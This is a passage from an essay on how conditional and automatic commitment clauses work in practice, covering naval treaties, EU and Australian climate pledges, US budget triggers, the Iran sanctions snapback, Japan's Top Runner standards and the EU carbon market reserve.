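The United States, Britain and France then negotiated how far to loosen the limit. The United States at first wanted no upper limit. The French feared that this would encourage other European navies to build larger ships, and the British argued that even a high limit was better than none, according to *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy) to the Secretary of State*. Britain wanted a limit of about 40,000 tons, partly because its home dockyards could not take ships more than 110 feet wide. The Americans would go no lower than 45,000, and on 30 June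 1938 the three countries signed a protocol at that figure. Britain announced that it would stay at 40,000 for the time being, and Germany signed a similar protocol with Britain the same day (Hansard (1938)).

Hall writes that the 1936 treaty's safeguarding clauses "appeared to offer loopholes big enough to steam a battleship through". The naval agreements of the period did affect what their signatories did, contrary to his claim that they had no effect. They led Britain to adopt 14-inch guns, and in 1937 British and American designers accepted compromises as they worked to fit 16-inch guns into 35,000-ton ships. The American *South Dakota* class came out of that work.

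The clauses probably made the treaty possible, because governments that already distrusted Japan would hardly have accepted fixed limits without them. The duty to consult also helped Britain and France get a new limit in 1938, when the United States had wanted none. So the clauses somewhat slowed the collapse of limits among countries that still wanted them. They did nothing to restrain Japan, which resented the limits and was already planning ships that no treaty power could match individually. They even gave Japan an excuse to build bigger ships. After the Americans invoked the clause, Japanese naval circles said that Japan would have to build bigger ships if the treaty powers did, according to a news agency report in Papers Past's *Navy Strength*, although the *Yamato* had already been under construction for five months.

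### The EU's offer of 30 per cent

In March 2007, EU leaders promised to cut emissions to 20 per cent below the 1990 level by 2020, regardless of what other countries did. They offered to raise the cut to 30 per cent if other developed countries committed to comparable reductions and the more advanced developing countries contributed adequately according to their responsibilities and capabilities.

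This clause would have tightened the EU's obligation, but it was far less automatic than the naval gun rule. EU law tied the stricter target to the Union's approval of an international climate agreement, in wording still found in the law firm Chatham Partners' copy of the carbon market directive. The European Commission would then have had to assess the agreement and propose new legislation, which governments and the European Parliament could amend. In practice, the clause provided for renegotiating the target, with a figure specified in advance.

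Whether the EU's conditions would be met depended on the Copenhagen climate summit of December 2009, which ended without a binding treaty. Countries submitted their own pledges, several of them also conditional. Japan offered to cut emissions to 25 per cent below 1990 levels if all the major economies joined a fair and effective agreement. The United States offered about 17 per cent below 2005 levels, subject to a climate law that the Senate never passed, and Canada tied its target to the American one. In the two-party game, one side has to move first and the other responds, but here the EU was waiting for Japan and the United States, Japan for the other big emitters, and the United States for its Senate.

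The word "comparable" was also hard to apply. The United States pledged a 17 per cent cut and the EU 20, but measured from 1990 the American cut was only about 4 per cent, because American emissions had grown since then. The Commission had suggested judging effort by income per head, emissions per unit of output, past reductions and population growth, but governments never agreed on a formula that combined them.

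European Sources Online's *EU chief urges more ambitious carbon target* (2010) noted that the conditions were still unmet when the Commission reviewed the offer in May 2010. But the recession had made cuts cheaper. The European Commission's *Analysis of options to move beyond 20% greenhouse gas emission reductions* (2010) put the cost of the 20 per cent target at €48 billion a year by 2020, down from the €70 billion expected two years earlier. A 30 per cent cut would cost €81 billion, only €11 billion more than governments had originally been prepared to pay for a 20 per cent cut.

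That July, British, French and German ministers argued for moving to 30 per cent regardless of what others did, because a weak target would leave European companies behind in low-carbon industries. Opponents replied that energy-intensive firms would lose business to countries with laxer rules, and that the EU would give up leverage in negotiations. That leverage was small, because the extra ten percentage points came to roughly 1 per cent of world emissions, which gave an American senator little incentive to vote for higher energy prices at home.

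In October 2010 environment ministers agreed to keep examining the options and return to them by the following spring, according to the Council of the European Union's *Analysis of options to move beyond 20% greenhouse gas emission reductions* (2010). Poland, which got most of its electricity from coal, blocked joint conclusions on deeper cuts in 2011 and again in 2012, when every other member state supported them. The EU never adopted the higher target. Because the clause had not been triggered, supporters of the target needed a new political decision, which one determined government could block.

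Emissions in the 27 countries that now make up the EU still fell to about a quarter below the 1990 level by 2019, and to about 31 per cent below it in 2020, when the pandemic shut much of the economy. The EU had therefore made the 30 per cent cut it had pledged conditionally, although none of the conditions had been met. This suggests that the 20 per cent target was undemanding, but it does not prove that a 30 per cent target would have been easy to meet, because recession, cheaper renewable power and the pandemic all contributed to the fall.

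Australia's pledge was more detailed. The country promised unconditionally to cut emissions to 5 per cent below the 2000 level by 2020. The cut would rise to 15 per cent if major developing economies agreed to restrain their emissions substantially and advanced economies made comparable commitments, and to 25 per cent under a global deal strong enough to hold greenhouse gases at 450 parts per million. In 2014 the government's statutory adviser, the Climate Change Authority, concluded that other countries' actions already justified going beyond 5 per cent, but the government kept that target. The more precise conditions had made it easier for the Authority to judge whether the trigger was met, but it could only advise the government on how to respond.

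### Why one rival can loosen a limit while tightening needs them all

In all these cases, a single holdout was enough to produce the looser rule. "We will tighten if everyone else does" and "we will loosen if anyone else doesn't" state the same condition. The American telegram of June 1937 described the gun rule as a conditional reduction from 16 inches to 14, while others saw it as a 14-inch limit that could rise to 16. On either reading, Japan's refusal meant a 16-inch limit.

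A clause that any one rival can trigger is more likely to be triggered when there are more rivals. If each of five rivals has a 90 per cent chance of complying, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all five comply is 59 per cent. With ten rivals it is 35 per cent. Even a friendly country can trigger such a clause. Congress had voted money for two American battleships on condition that another signatory of the 1930 treaty began replacing its own, according to a text in the online archive ibiblio. Britain ordered two in July 1936, and American construction followed. One rival is also enough to trigger OpenAI's competitor clause, which lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones.

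The standard of proof can also differ between loosening and tightening. In 1938, rumours and a refusal to answer were enough to justify loosening, whereas the EU wanted an international agreement before it would tighten. Both choices are understandable, because wrongly trusting a rival is riskier for a government than wrongly doubting one. But under these standards, a limit may loosen on a false alarm and fail to tighten when rivals are cooperating.

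The pattern has exceptions. When a clause only permits loosening, one defection does not force anyone to loosen. Britain tolerated French and Italian construction for six years, and in April 1938 France said that it would stay at 35,000 tons unless another European power went higher. Tightening clauses can also succeed when few parties are involved. In 1936 Germany would accept the new naval limits only if the Soviet Union did, and the Soviets insisted on the same from Germany. Britain negotiated with both and signed a treaty with each on 17 July 1937, so neither had to go first. In return, Britain made concessions, including allowing 16-inch guns on new Soviet battleships and exempting the Soviet fleet in the Far East. This approach did not solve the problem of verification. Germany was meanwhile building the *Bismarck*, which it declared at 35,000 tons but which actually displaced more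 than 41,000.

With more parties, a threshold can replace unanimity. In *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments*, Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues (2023) propose that countries make binding pledges that depend on what others pledge. Their model is an agreement among American states to give their presidential electors to the winner of the national popular vote, but only once states with 270 of the 538 electors have joined. No state has to act before then, and no single state can block the agreement. The states have been trying to reach 270 since 2007.

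The Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty that preceded Paris, shows that such a threshold can be reached without the largest rival. It needed ratification by 55 countries, including industrial countries that had produced at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States refused to ratify, but its share of about 36 per cent was not quite enough to block the treaty, which took effect in 2005 after Russia joined. Canada, bound by limits that did not apply to the United States, its largest trading partner, announced its withdrawal in 2011.

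## Who can switch a trigger off: US budget rules and the Iran sanctions snapback

The US Congress can amend or repeal its own automatic spending cuts with an ordinary law, and it has done so to most of the cuts that have come due since 1985. This makes them easier to escape than the Kyoto Protocol, which Canada could leave only after giving a year's notice. The snapback of sanctions on Iran, which the UN Security Council created in 2015, differed in that Iran and its supporters could not cancel it on their own. The sanctions returned in September 2025 over the objections of Iran, Russia and China.

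### Deficit targets that Congress could revise

In 1985 the federal deficit was $212 billion, or 5.1 per cent of GDP. President Reagan and Congress wanted to reduce it but disagreed about what to cut. The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act of that December set a maximum deficit for each fiscal year, falling to zero in 1991, and left later Congresses to decide how to meet those limits.

If the projected deficit was too high, the president had to cancel enough spending to remove the excess, a procedure called sequestration. Half the cuts fell on defence and half on other programmes. Within each half, nearly every non-exempt programme lost the same percentage. Social Security pensions, food stamps and Medicaid (health insurance for people on low incomes) were exempt. Medicare (health insurance for older people) could lose only 1 or 2 per cent.

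The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Budget Controls in Effect Between 1985 and 2002* (2011) describes how officials measured the deficit. Each August, the president's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) projected the deficit for the fiscal year starting in October. The Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit agency, reviewed their figures and told the president how much to cut. Congress then had until October to find the savings some other way. From fiscal 1987, the deficit could exceed its target by up to $10 billion without triggering cuts.

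The first cuts, for fiscal 1986, took 4.9 per cent from the affected defence programmes and 4.3 per cent from the others. In July 1986 the Supreme Court struck down the mechanism in *Bowsher v. Synar*. Several members of Congress and a union of Treasury employees had challenged the Comptroller General's role, according to the case syllabus. The Comptroller General's figures bound the president, which made the role executive, but only Congress could start proceedings to remove a Comptroller General. The Court held that Congress may not give an officer it controls the power to execute a law. Congress then passed the 1986 cuts again as an ordinary law, according to the Senate Budget Committee, but the later targets no longer had automatic enforcement.

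Congress fixed the mechanism in September 1987 by giving the final calculation to the director of OMB, who works for the president. This satisfied the Constitution, but it gave the calculation to one of the parties the law was meant to restrain. The 1987 law also raised the deficit targets and delayed the deadline for a balanced budget to 1993.

| Fiscal year | Target set in 1985 ($bn) | Target set in 1987 ($bn) | Actual deficit ($bn) |
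|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 171.9 | – | 221 |
| 1987 | 144 | – | 150 |
| 1988 | 108 | 144 | 155 |
| 1989 | 72 | 136 | 153 |
| 1990 | 36 | 100 | 221 |
| 1991 | 0 | 64 | 269 |

The deficit came closest to its target in fiscal 1987, the year with no automatic enforcement. A tax reform had temporarily raised revenue.

One weakness was that the trigger depended on a forecast. If the August projection was low enough, no cuts followed, however large the deficit later turned out to be. Van de Water said in testimony for the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities that the Reagan and Bush administrations used overly optimistic estimates to shrink or eliminate the required cuts. The government also sold assets and moved payments from one year to another. *Federal Budget Rules* (Auerbach, 2008) cites an estimate that about half the deficit reduction of the period came from such one-time savings. By 1989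 Senator Hollings, one of the law's sponsors, was complaining that politicians used it as a shield against criticism (Los Angeles Times, 1989).

When cuts did come due, Congress usually softened them. *Budget Sequesters* (Keith, 2004) lists what happened to each. Cuts of $20 billion for fiscal 1988 lasted from 20 October to 22 December 1987, when a budget agreement replaced them. Congress reduced the fiscal 1990 cuts from $16.1 billion to $4.55 billion.

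In October 1990 OMB projected a deficit of $147.3 billion for fiscal 1991, against a target of $64 billion. Closing the gap would have required cutting the affected defence programmes by 34.7 per cent and the other affected programmes by 31.6 per cent. President George H. W. Bush and congressional leaders instead agreed on a plan to reduce deficits by $500 billion over five years, and Congress replaced the old mechanism with the Budget Enforcement Act.

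The new act capped the spending that Congress approves each year and required lawmakers to offset the cost of new tax cuts and benefits. This was a fairer trigger because legislators control the laws they pass but not recessions. It held reasonably well until the budget moved into surplus in 1998. Congress then began to label ordinary spending as an emergency, which exempted it. Phil Gramm, another of the 1985 law's sponsors, recalled in *Gramm-Rudman as a Deficit Control Device* (2011) that even the census, which the Constitution requires every ten years, had been labeled an emergency. In 2002 Congress erased the remaining balances. The only automatic cut under the 1990 act that Congress had let stand took $13 from every million dollars of domestic spending.

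### Doctors' fees and the growing cliff

In 1997 Congress adopted the Sustainable Growth Rate, a formula for setting the fees Medicare paid doctors. Fees rose roughly in line with the cost of running a practice if total spending on doctors stayed within a target. If spending exceeded the target, the formula cut later fees by up to 7 per cent a year until the government had recovered the excess.

Medicare's Sustainable Growth Rate formula cut physician fees by 4.8 per cent in 2002. Congress allowed no further cuts, and between 2003 and April 2014 it passed 17 laws overriding the formula, some for only a month, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Sustainable Growth Rate (SGR) and Medicare Physician Payments* (2015).

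The overrides made the next scheduled cut larger. From 2006, each override provided that when it expired, fees would be set as if it had never existed. If the formula requires a 5 per cent cut every year and Congress freezes fees for three years, a $100 fee stays at $100 and then drops in the fourth year to about $81, the same level it would have reached after four annual cuts. The cut scheduled for January 2012 was 27.4 per cent. Cuts of that size would have given many doctors reason to turn Medicare patients away, so Congress had an even stronger reason to cancel them.

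Budget accounting kept the formula in law long after anyone expected to use it. CBO has to assume that current law will take effect, so its forecasts included savings from fee cuts that Congress was going to cancel, which made repeal look very expensive. In July 2012 CBO put the cost of freezing fees for ten years at $273 billion, while a short delay cost a small fraction of that. Slower growth in health spending cut the estimate to $138 billion by February 2013. *Medicare legislation repeals flawed physician payment formula, avoids cuts* (Backer, 2015) reports that the Senate voted 92–8 for repeal in April 2015, when a cut of 21.2 per cent was about to take effect.

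### The cuts that went ahead in 2013

The Budget Control Act of 2011 capped annual spending for ten years and set up a bipartisan committee to find further savings. If the committee failed, automatic cuts would follow, split between defence and other programmes. The committee did fail, and Congress postponed the cuts by two months, then let them begin on 1 March 2013. They came to $85 billion in the first fiscal year, about 8 per cent of the affected defence spending and 5 per cent of most other affected spending.

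Hardly anyone in Congress had wanted these cuts, but overriding them required the consent of both parties. The cuts went ahead because Democrats, who held the White House and the Senate, wanted tax increases in any replacement, and Republicans, who held the House, refused.

Once cuts inconvenienced enough people, the parties found it easier to agree. In April 2013, unpaid leave for air traffic controllers delayed flights, and within days Congress passed a law that let the aviation agency pay them from other funds. That December, Congress raised the spending caps for two years, and it did so again in 2015, 2018 and 2019. The 2018 deal reversed $80 billion of the $97 billion in cuts planned for that fiscal year, according to *Discretionary Spending Levels Under the Bipartisan Budget Act of 2018* (Driessen and Labonte, 2018).

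A 2 per cent cut in Medicare payments began at the same time but lasted much longer. Congress suspended it during the pandemic but has extended it several times, because each extension counts as a saving that can pay for something else.

### A trigger that has never fired

The Statutory Pay-As-You-Go (PAYGO) Act of 2010 revived the 1990s rule on new taxes and benefits. OMB records the estimated cost of each new law on two scorecards, one averaged over five years and the other over ten. When a session of Congress ends, if either scorecard shows a net cost for the coming budget year, the president has 14 days to order cuts in benefit programmes large enough to offset that cost.

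No president has ever had to issue such an order. The Congressional Research Service's *Budgetary Effects Excluded or Eliminated from the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Scorecards* (2026) explains why. Between 2010 and 2025, Congress kept some or all of the effects of 82 laws off the scorecards, and five other laws erased the balances already there. Together these steps removed $17.07 trillion from the ten-year scorecard. In December 2022, Congress postponed the costs due in 2023 and 2024 by moving them to the 2025 scorecards, and two years later it set them to zero, according to Lynch (2026).

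The largest test came from the laws of 2025, chiefly the tax and spending act that President Trump signed in July. OMB estimated that they would add $2.65 trillion to deficits over five years and $4.44 trillion over ten, which averages $529 billion a year on the five-year scorecard and $444 billion on the ten-year one. The president has to offset the larger annual amount with spending cuts, but so many programmes are exempt that the cuts could have reached only about $200 billion, according to the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *OMB Confirms Congressional Punt on PAYGO*. In August, House Budget Committee Democrats' *Trump's Big Ugly Law Triggers $536 Billion in Medicare Cuts* (2025) warned that Medicare would lose $536 billion over a decade, a figure it attributed to CBO.

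In November 2025, Congress set both scorecards to zero in the law that ended a government shutdown. In January, the Office of Management and Budget (2026) gave notice that no cuts were needed. Officially, the trigger's condition has never been met, because Congress changes the scorecards before the budget office checks them.

### Iran and the vote to keep sanctions lifted

A Security Council resolution needs votes from nine of the fifteen members and no veto from the United States, Russia, China, Britain or France. This rule normally makes sanctions hard to impose, but under Resolution 2231, which endorsed the nuclear deal with Iran in July 2015, it made them hard to keep lifted.

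Under paragraph 11, a participant in the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance" by another participant. The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution continuing the sanctions relief. If it did not, all the earlier UN sanctions came back (UN News, 2025). Russia and China could veto new sanctions but could not block the return of the old ones, because that required a resolution that other permanent members could veto.

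The clause still left open to dispute who could start the process. The United States had left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, and Iran then gradually stopped observing the limits. In August 2020 the Trump administration tried to use paragraph 11 anyway. Nearly every other Council member replied that a country that had left the deal was no longer a participant, and the Council's president took no action. The United States declared the UN sanctions restored, but almost no other country applied them.

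France, Germany and Britain, which had stayed in the deal, gave notice on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the clause was due to expire. They offered to postpone the deadline if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its inspection obligations and dealt with its stock of highly enriched uranium. In their view Iran did not seriously engage with the offer, while Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, insisted that Iran had made good proposals of its own, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*.

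On 19 September the Council voted on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. The United Nations reported that Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for it, nine members voted against and two abstained. A week later Russia and China proposed extending the deal by six months, and the vote was again four to nine (Scoop's *UN Security Council Blocks China-Russia Resolution On Iran Sanctions* (2025)). The sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September. They include an arms embargo, limits on ballistic missile development, asset freezes, travel bans and a ban on transferring nuclear technology (Massoud's *UN Security Council votes to reimpose 'snapback' sanctions on Iran* (2025)).

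Russia and China argued that the European countries' notice had no legal effect because those countries had themselves failed to honour the deal and skipped its procedure for settling disputes. In October the two governments joined Iran in declaring that Resolution 2231 and all its restrictions had expired on the 18th.

The sanctions therefore came back in law, but not everywhere in practice. The European Union and Britain restored their own measures within days. Russia and China could not stop the snapback, but they refused to recognise the UN sanctions. Because each government enforces an embargo on its own exporters, the two countries could decline to enforce the embargo, and they are among those most able to sell Iran advanced weapons.

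### Defaults, overrides and the size of the threat

One explanation for these different outcomes is that the default and the power to override it matter more than the severity of the threat. Both the American cuts and the Iran sanctions were set to take effect if nobody acted, so the difference was in who had to agree to stop them. The American politicians who could cancel the cuts would otherwise have had to defend them to voters. Iran had no vote in the UN Security Council, and its supporters there needed the consent of three governments that wanted the sanctions back.

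Auerbach observes that federal budget rules stop operating once they stray too far from what most legislators want. A majority can repeal the rules it adopted, much as Anthropic and OpenAI can rewrite their own safety frameworks. Nearly all American states, by comparison, must balance their budgets every year, often under their constitutions, and Auerbach notes that they respond rapidly and sharply when revenue falls.

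Severity mattered too, but a harsher threat was often less believable.

| Automatic cut | Size | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 1986 | 4.3–4.9% | Took full effect |
| Fiscal 1988 | 8.5–10.5% | Replaced after two months |
| Fiscal 1990 | 4.3–5.3% | Reduced by almost three-quarters |
| Fiscal 1991 | 31.6–34.7% | Replaced by a budget deal |
| Doctors' fees, 2002 | 4.8% | Took full effect |
| Doctors' fees, 2012 | 27.4% | Cancelled |
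| Fiscal 2013 | About 5–8% for most programmes | Took effect, then softened |

Congress let some cuts of about 5 per cent take effect, but none of more than about 10 per cent. *Why incremental adjustments are a better approach to automatic budget enforcement*, from the advocacy group Americans for Prosperity, draws a similar lesson and recommends small changes that grow over ten years, since the full PAYGO cuts would wipe out some programmes. The sanctions on Iran returned despite being severe, probably because the governments that could have stopped them would bear little of the cost. With so few cases, it is hard to separate the effect of holding the override from the effect of bearing the cost of the response.

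Defenders of the budget triggers reply that the size of the cuts is the wrong measure of success. Gramm told the Senate that the aim had always been to make the threat "force compromise and action". The 1990 agreement supports his view, since it was meant to cut the deficit by an average of $100 billion a year, more than the $83 billion that the automatic cuts would have saved in one year. The deficit still rose to a record because of a recession and the cost of rescuing failed savings banks.

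Hahm, Kamlet and colleagues (1992), in *The influence of the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act on federal budgetary outcomes, 1986-1989*, estimate that the act had reduced spending by $59 billion by fiscal 1989. The threat of cuts gave the affected agencies and their allies in Congress a reason to reach a budget agreement. Exempt programmes faced no such threat and, if anything, grew faster than before. Auerbach also found that the budget rules had some effect, though he considered any success in controlling deficits highly tentative. He suggests that even a repealable rule might work because a majority may want to keep it. Each legislator may prefer a low deficit but still press for local spending because everyone else does, and a shared limit forces those demands to compete with one another.

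Medicare's formula may have had a similar effect, since most of the 17 overrides froze fees instead of raising them, and a freeze is a cut after inflation. Such an effect is much harder to find for PAYGO in 2025. Congress passed the July law when the automatic cuts were already in statute, and canceled them four months later without finding any of the savings.

A threat that the other side cannot cancel does not guarantee a deal either. Iran could not cancel the threat by Britain, France and Germany to restore sanctions, but it still did not accept their terms. After the sanctions returned, Iran moved to suspend a recent agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors the three countries had wanted it to readmit.

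## Environmental rules that tighten by formula: Top Runner standards, the EU carbon market reserve and the Swiss carbon levy

Congress cancelled or softened most of its automatic cuts, but some environmental formulas have run for years with much less interference. Japan bases its efficiency standards on the best appliances on sale. The EU withholds permits from its carbon market when companies hold too many unused ones, and Switzerland raised its carbon levy when emissions missed a target. Good performance makes the Japanese standards stricter, whereas bad performance raised the Swiss levy, and this difference affects whether anyone gains by hiding how well they can perform.

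### Japan's Top Runner standards

Japan introduced efficiency standards for appliances in 1980, but officials seldom revised them and set most of them by negotiating with industry. Under the Top Runner programme, which began in 1999, officials find the most efficient model on the market for each type of product, then set a target that also allows for the technical progress they expect over the next few years (ECCJ 2019, a training textbook from the Energy Conservation Center, Japan). Manufacturers and importers must meet the target by a set year, usually five to ten years ahead. After that year, officials find the new best model and repeat the process.

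The target applies to the average of all the products a manufacturer sells in a category, weighted by sales. *Top Runner Programme*, a summary by the International Energy Agency, notes that a company can therefore keep less efficient models on the market if it sells enough efficient ones. For example, a company that sells 600,000 refrigerators using 300 kWh of electricity a year and 400,000 using 400 kWh has an average of 340 kWh. If the target is 320 kWh, the company can meet it by shifting 200,000 sales to the efficient model, without improving either model.

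The Top Runner programme now covers 32 products, including insulation and windows, according to Kim (2025) of Japan's Institute of Energy Economics. If a company misses a target, the government can issue a recommendation, publicise the failure, order improvements and finally impose a fine of up to a million yen, or several thousand dollars. A fine that small would hardly worry a large manufacturer, which probably cares more about the publicity.

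Early results mostly beat the official forecasts, as figures from ECCJ (2006) show.

| Product | Forecast improvement | Actual improvement | Period (fiscal years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television sets | 16.4% | 25.7% | 1997–2003 |
| Video recorders | 58.7% | 73.6% | 1997–2003 |
| Air conditioners | 66.1% | 67.8% | 1997–2004 |
| Refrigerators | 30.5% | 55.2% | 1998–2004 |
| Freezers | 22.9% | 29.6% | 1998–2004 |
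| Petrol cars | 23.0% by 2010 | 22.0% by 2004 | From 1995 |

The percentages do not all measure the same thing. For refrigerators, 55.2 per cent is the fall in electricity use, from 647 to 290 kWh a year. For air conditioners, 67.8 per cent is the rise in cooling per unit of electricity, so the same cooling took about 40 per cent less electricity. Refrigerators therefore improved more than air conditioners, despite the smaller percentage. Across 13 product groups, officials had expected an average improvement of 35 per cent and manufacturers achieved 48 per cent, according to the energy-efficiency website bigEE.

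It is less clear how much of this the programme caused. Every manufacturer in Japan faced the same targets, so there is no comparison group, and appliances would have become more efficient to some extent anyway. The government also introduced energy labels, awards for shops that promoted efficient products, green purchasing rules for public bodies and tax breaks for efficient cars. Efficiency gains may have beaten the forecasts because the forecasts were too low, especially as manufacturers helped to set the targets. Perhaps the best evidence of an effect is bigEE's report that appliance makers raised research spending by 9.5 per cent in response to the targets and labels.

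Some of the improvement appeared mainly in test results. In 2006 Japan changed its refrigerator test because refrigerators used far more electricity in homes than the old test had suggested. Carmakers could also get easier fuel-economy targets by making cars heavier. The targets dropped in steps as weight increased, so adding a few kilograms could move a car into an easier class. Ito and Sallee (2018), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, found an unusual number of models just above the weights at which the target dropped. They estimated that manufacturers had made about a tenth of cars heavier in response, by 110 kilograms on average. Extra weight makes a car burn more fuel and cause more harm in a collision.

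### The best 12 per cent

The US Clean Air Act also bases limits on the best performers, but it uses a group of them and counts only what they have already achieved. For each industry that emits hazardous air pollutants, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must set a limit for existing plants at least as strict as the average of the best-performing 12 per cent, or of the best five if the industry has fewer than 30 plants. New plants must match the best similar plant in operation. The EPA considers cost only when deciding whether to set a limit stricter than these minimums.

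Averaging protects an industry from having to match a single exceptional plant, which may have unusual equipment or raw materials. Top Runner officials deal with the same problem by excluding some products with special technology, as they did with hybrid cars in a later round of fuel-economy targets.

Unlike the Top Runner standards, the American floor normally tightens only once. The EPA must review its limits at least every eight years, but federal judges have held that it does not have to recalculate the floor each time. Congress also told the agency to leave out of the calculation plants that had only recently reached the strictest emission rates, so a company that cleans up early does not immediately raise the standard for its whole industry.

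The EU uses a similar standard to decide how many free carbon permits to give factories. The benchmark is the performance of the most efficient 10 per cent of producers, according to EcoPolitic's *The European Commission has presented new benchmarks for CO₂ emissions*. A factory that emits more per tonne of product has to buy permits for the excess. Anthropic's promise to match rivals' better safeguards is a looser standard of the same type.

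### The ratchet effect

If the best product on the market sets the future minimum standard, a manufacturer may prefer not to reveal how good its product could be. Economists first studied this problem in Soviet factories, where a manager who exceeded the annual plan could expect a harder plan the next year.

Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet" Principle and Performance Incentives*, gave a simple model. A factory receives a bonus b for every unit it produces above its target. The planner then raises the next target by a fraction λ of the excess. Producing one more unit now earns b, but it raises the next target by λ, the one after that by λ(1 − λ), and so on. With an interest rate of r per period, the lost future bonuses are worth bλ/(r + λ) today, which leaves the factory with

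b · r/(r + λ).

If the interest rate is 10 per cent per period and the planner adds half of any excess output to the next target, an extra unit is worth only a sixth of the official bonus to the manager. The manager therefore produces less than the bonus was meant to encourage.

In Weitzman's model the formula for raising targets is fixed. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1985), in *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, instead considered a planner who does not know how efficient a firm is, learns something from its output and then chooses the best terms. An efficient firm may imitate an inefficient one to keep its easy terms. The planner can overcome this by offering a larger reward at the start, so that the firm gains enough from high output to reveal its efficiency. A planner who could promise not to use the information later would avoid the problem, but such a promise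 is hard to believe, for the same reason that Kydland and Prescott's government could not credibly refuse to build levees.

The same incentive can arise with product standards. Suppose an air-conditioner maker knows how to cut electricity use by 30 per cent, while its regulator believes 10 per cent is the limit. Selling the better model now would bring in an extra 5 million, but the regulator would then require a 30 per cent cut across the maker's whole range, which would cost 12 million in the next period. If the maker sold only the 10 per cent model, the next standard would cost it 3 million.

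| | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell the better model | +5 | −12 | −7 |
| Hold it back | 0 | −3 | −3 |

The maker is 4 million better off holding the model back, so customers go without a better air conditioner that it already knows how to build.

This result depends on the maker being the only one that can set the higher standard. Let p be the probability that no rival would reveal a 30 per cent model, and let δ be the weight the maker gives to costs in the next period. Selling the better model is then worthwhile if

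5 > 9δp.

If the maker gives future costs full weight, it sells the better model as long as it sees at least a 45 per cent chance that a rival would reveal one anyway. A longer wait before the new standard applies lowers δ, which also favours selling. The formula leaves out another reason to reveal a good product: a stricter standard can hurt slower competitors more than the company that is ahead.

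People hold back when they expect good performance to bring a harder target. The sociologist Donald Roy worked in a Chicago machine shop in 1944 and 1945 and described it in *Quota Restriction and Goldbricking in a Machine Shop* (1952). The shop paid machinists by the piece, and on easy jobs they stopped work when they had earned about $1.25 an hour, because they expected management to cut the rate if they earned more. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011), participants held back substantially when one employer faced one worker, but hardly at all when either employers or workers had to compete.

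That result may explain why Top Runner has worked without manufacturers obviously holding back their best designs. Japanese appliance makers compete fiercely, the deadlines are years away, and a company that kept its best refrigerator off the market would lose customers at once. Direct evidence is scarce, partly because there is usually no public record of products that were never built. The gains above forecast are also ambiguous, because they would have occurred if manufacturers had ignored the next round of targets and competed on efficiency, or if they had held back good designs until officials had set the first round.

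### A reserve that withdraws carbon permits

The EU Emissions Trading System, which began in 2005, requires power plants, factories and some other emitters to surrender one allowance for each tonne of CO2 they emit. The EU auctions most of the allowances and reduces the total every year. Companies can save unused ones for later. After the 2008 recession, emissions fell and companies accumulated a surplus of about 1.75 billion allowances by the end of 2012. The price of an allowance dropped below €10.

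In 2015 the EU created the Market Stability Reserve, which has automatically adjusted allowance auctions since 2019. Each year the European Commission publishes the surplus, which it calls the total number of allowances in circulation. The Commission's *Publication of the total number of allowances in circulation in 2025* (2026) contains the rules.

| Surplus, in millions of allowances | Change to auctions over the next 12 months |
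|---|---|
| Above 1,096 | 24 per cent of the surplus goes into the reserve |
| 833 to 1,096 | The amount above 833 goes into the reserve |
| 400 to 833 | None |
| Below 400 | The reserve releases 100 million |

With a surplus of 1,200 million allowances, the rule withdraws 24 per cent, or 288 million. If new allowances otherwise matched emissions, the next surplus would be 912 million. That is in the middle band, so the rule would withdraw 79 million, bringing the surplus to 833 million, where withdrawals stop. In practice, a surplus of 1,148 million for 2024 led to a withdrawal of 275.5 million, and a surplus of 1,023 million for 2025 is leading to a withdrawal of 190.5 million between September 2026 and August 2027.

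The 1,096 million threshold prevents a sudden change in the size of withdrawals, because at that level 24 per cent of the surplus equals the amount above 833 million. Before a 2023 reform introduced the middle band, withdrawals jumped from zero to 200 million as soon as the surplus passed 833 million.

The reserve can return allowances to the market as well as withdraw them, so without cancellation it would be an escalator. In 2018 the EU added a rule that, from 2023, cancels allowances in the reserve above a set limit. The limit was at first the number auctioned in the previous year, and since 2024 it has been 400 million. Cancelled allowances can never return, so this part of the mechanism is a ratchet.

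By the end of 2024, the reserve had taken in 2.7 billion allowances from the market, on top of 900 million that the EU had withheld earlier. The EU had cancelled 3.2 billion of these, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Decision of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The cancelled allowances equal about twice the average yearly emissions covered by the market since 2013. Cancellation may have prevented less than 3.2 billion tonnes of emissions, since companies might never have used some of those allowances.

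The effect on the price is also hard to isolate. The price hardly moved while all the allowances in the reserve were due to return to the market. It rose from about €8 to €25 during 2018, when the EU adopted cancellation, and briefly passed €100 in February 2023. This suggests that permanently withdrawing allowances affected the price more than delaying them. But the 2018 reform also made the emissions cap fall faster, and high gas prices later led power companies to burn more coal, which requires more allowances. *Understanding the explosive trend in EU ETS prices* (2019) found signs of a bubble and suggested that the reform had encouraged speculation.

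### How an announced emissions cut can backfire

Under a fixed cap, closing a coal plant does not reduce total emissions. The plant's owner no longer needs its allowances, their price falls and somebody else uses them. Economists call this the waterbed effect, because pushing down in one place makes the water rise in another. With cancellation, a cut can either lower or raise total emissions, depending on when it happens.

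Gerlagh, Heijmans and Rosendahl (2020), in *An Endogenous Emission Cap Produces a Green Paradox*, show this with two periods. The EU issues s₁ allowances in the first and plans to issue s₂ in the second. Companies save b allowances for the second period, and the EU cancels a fraction δ of that number from later supply. Total emissions are then

E = s₁ + s₂ − δb.

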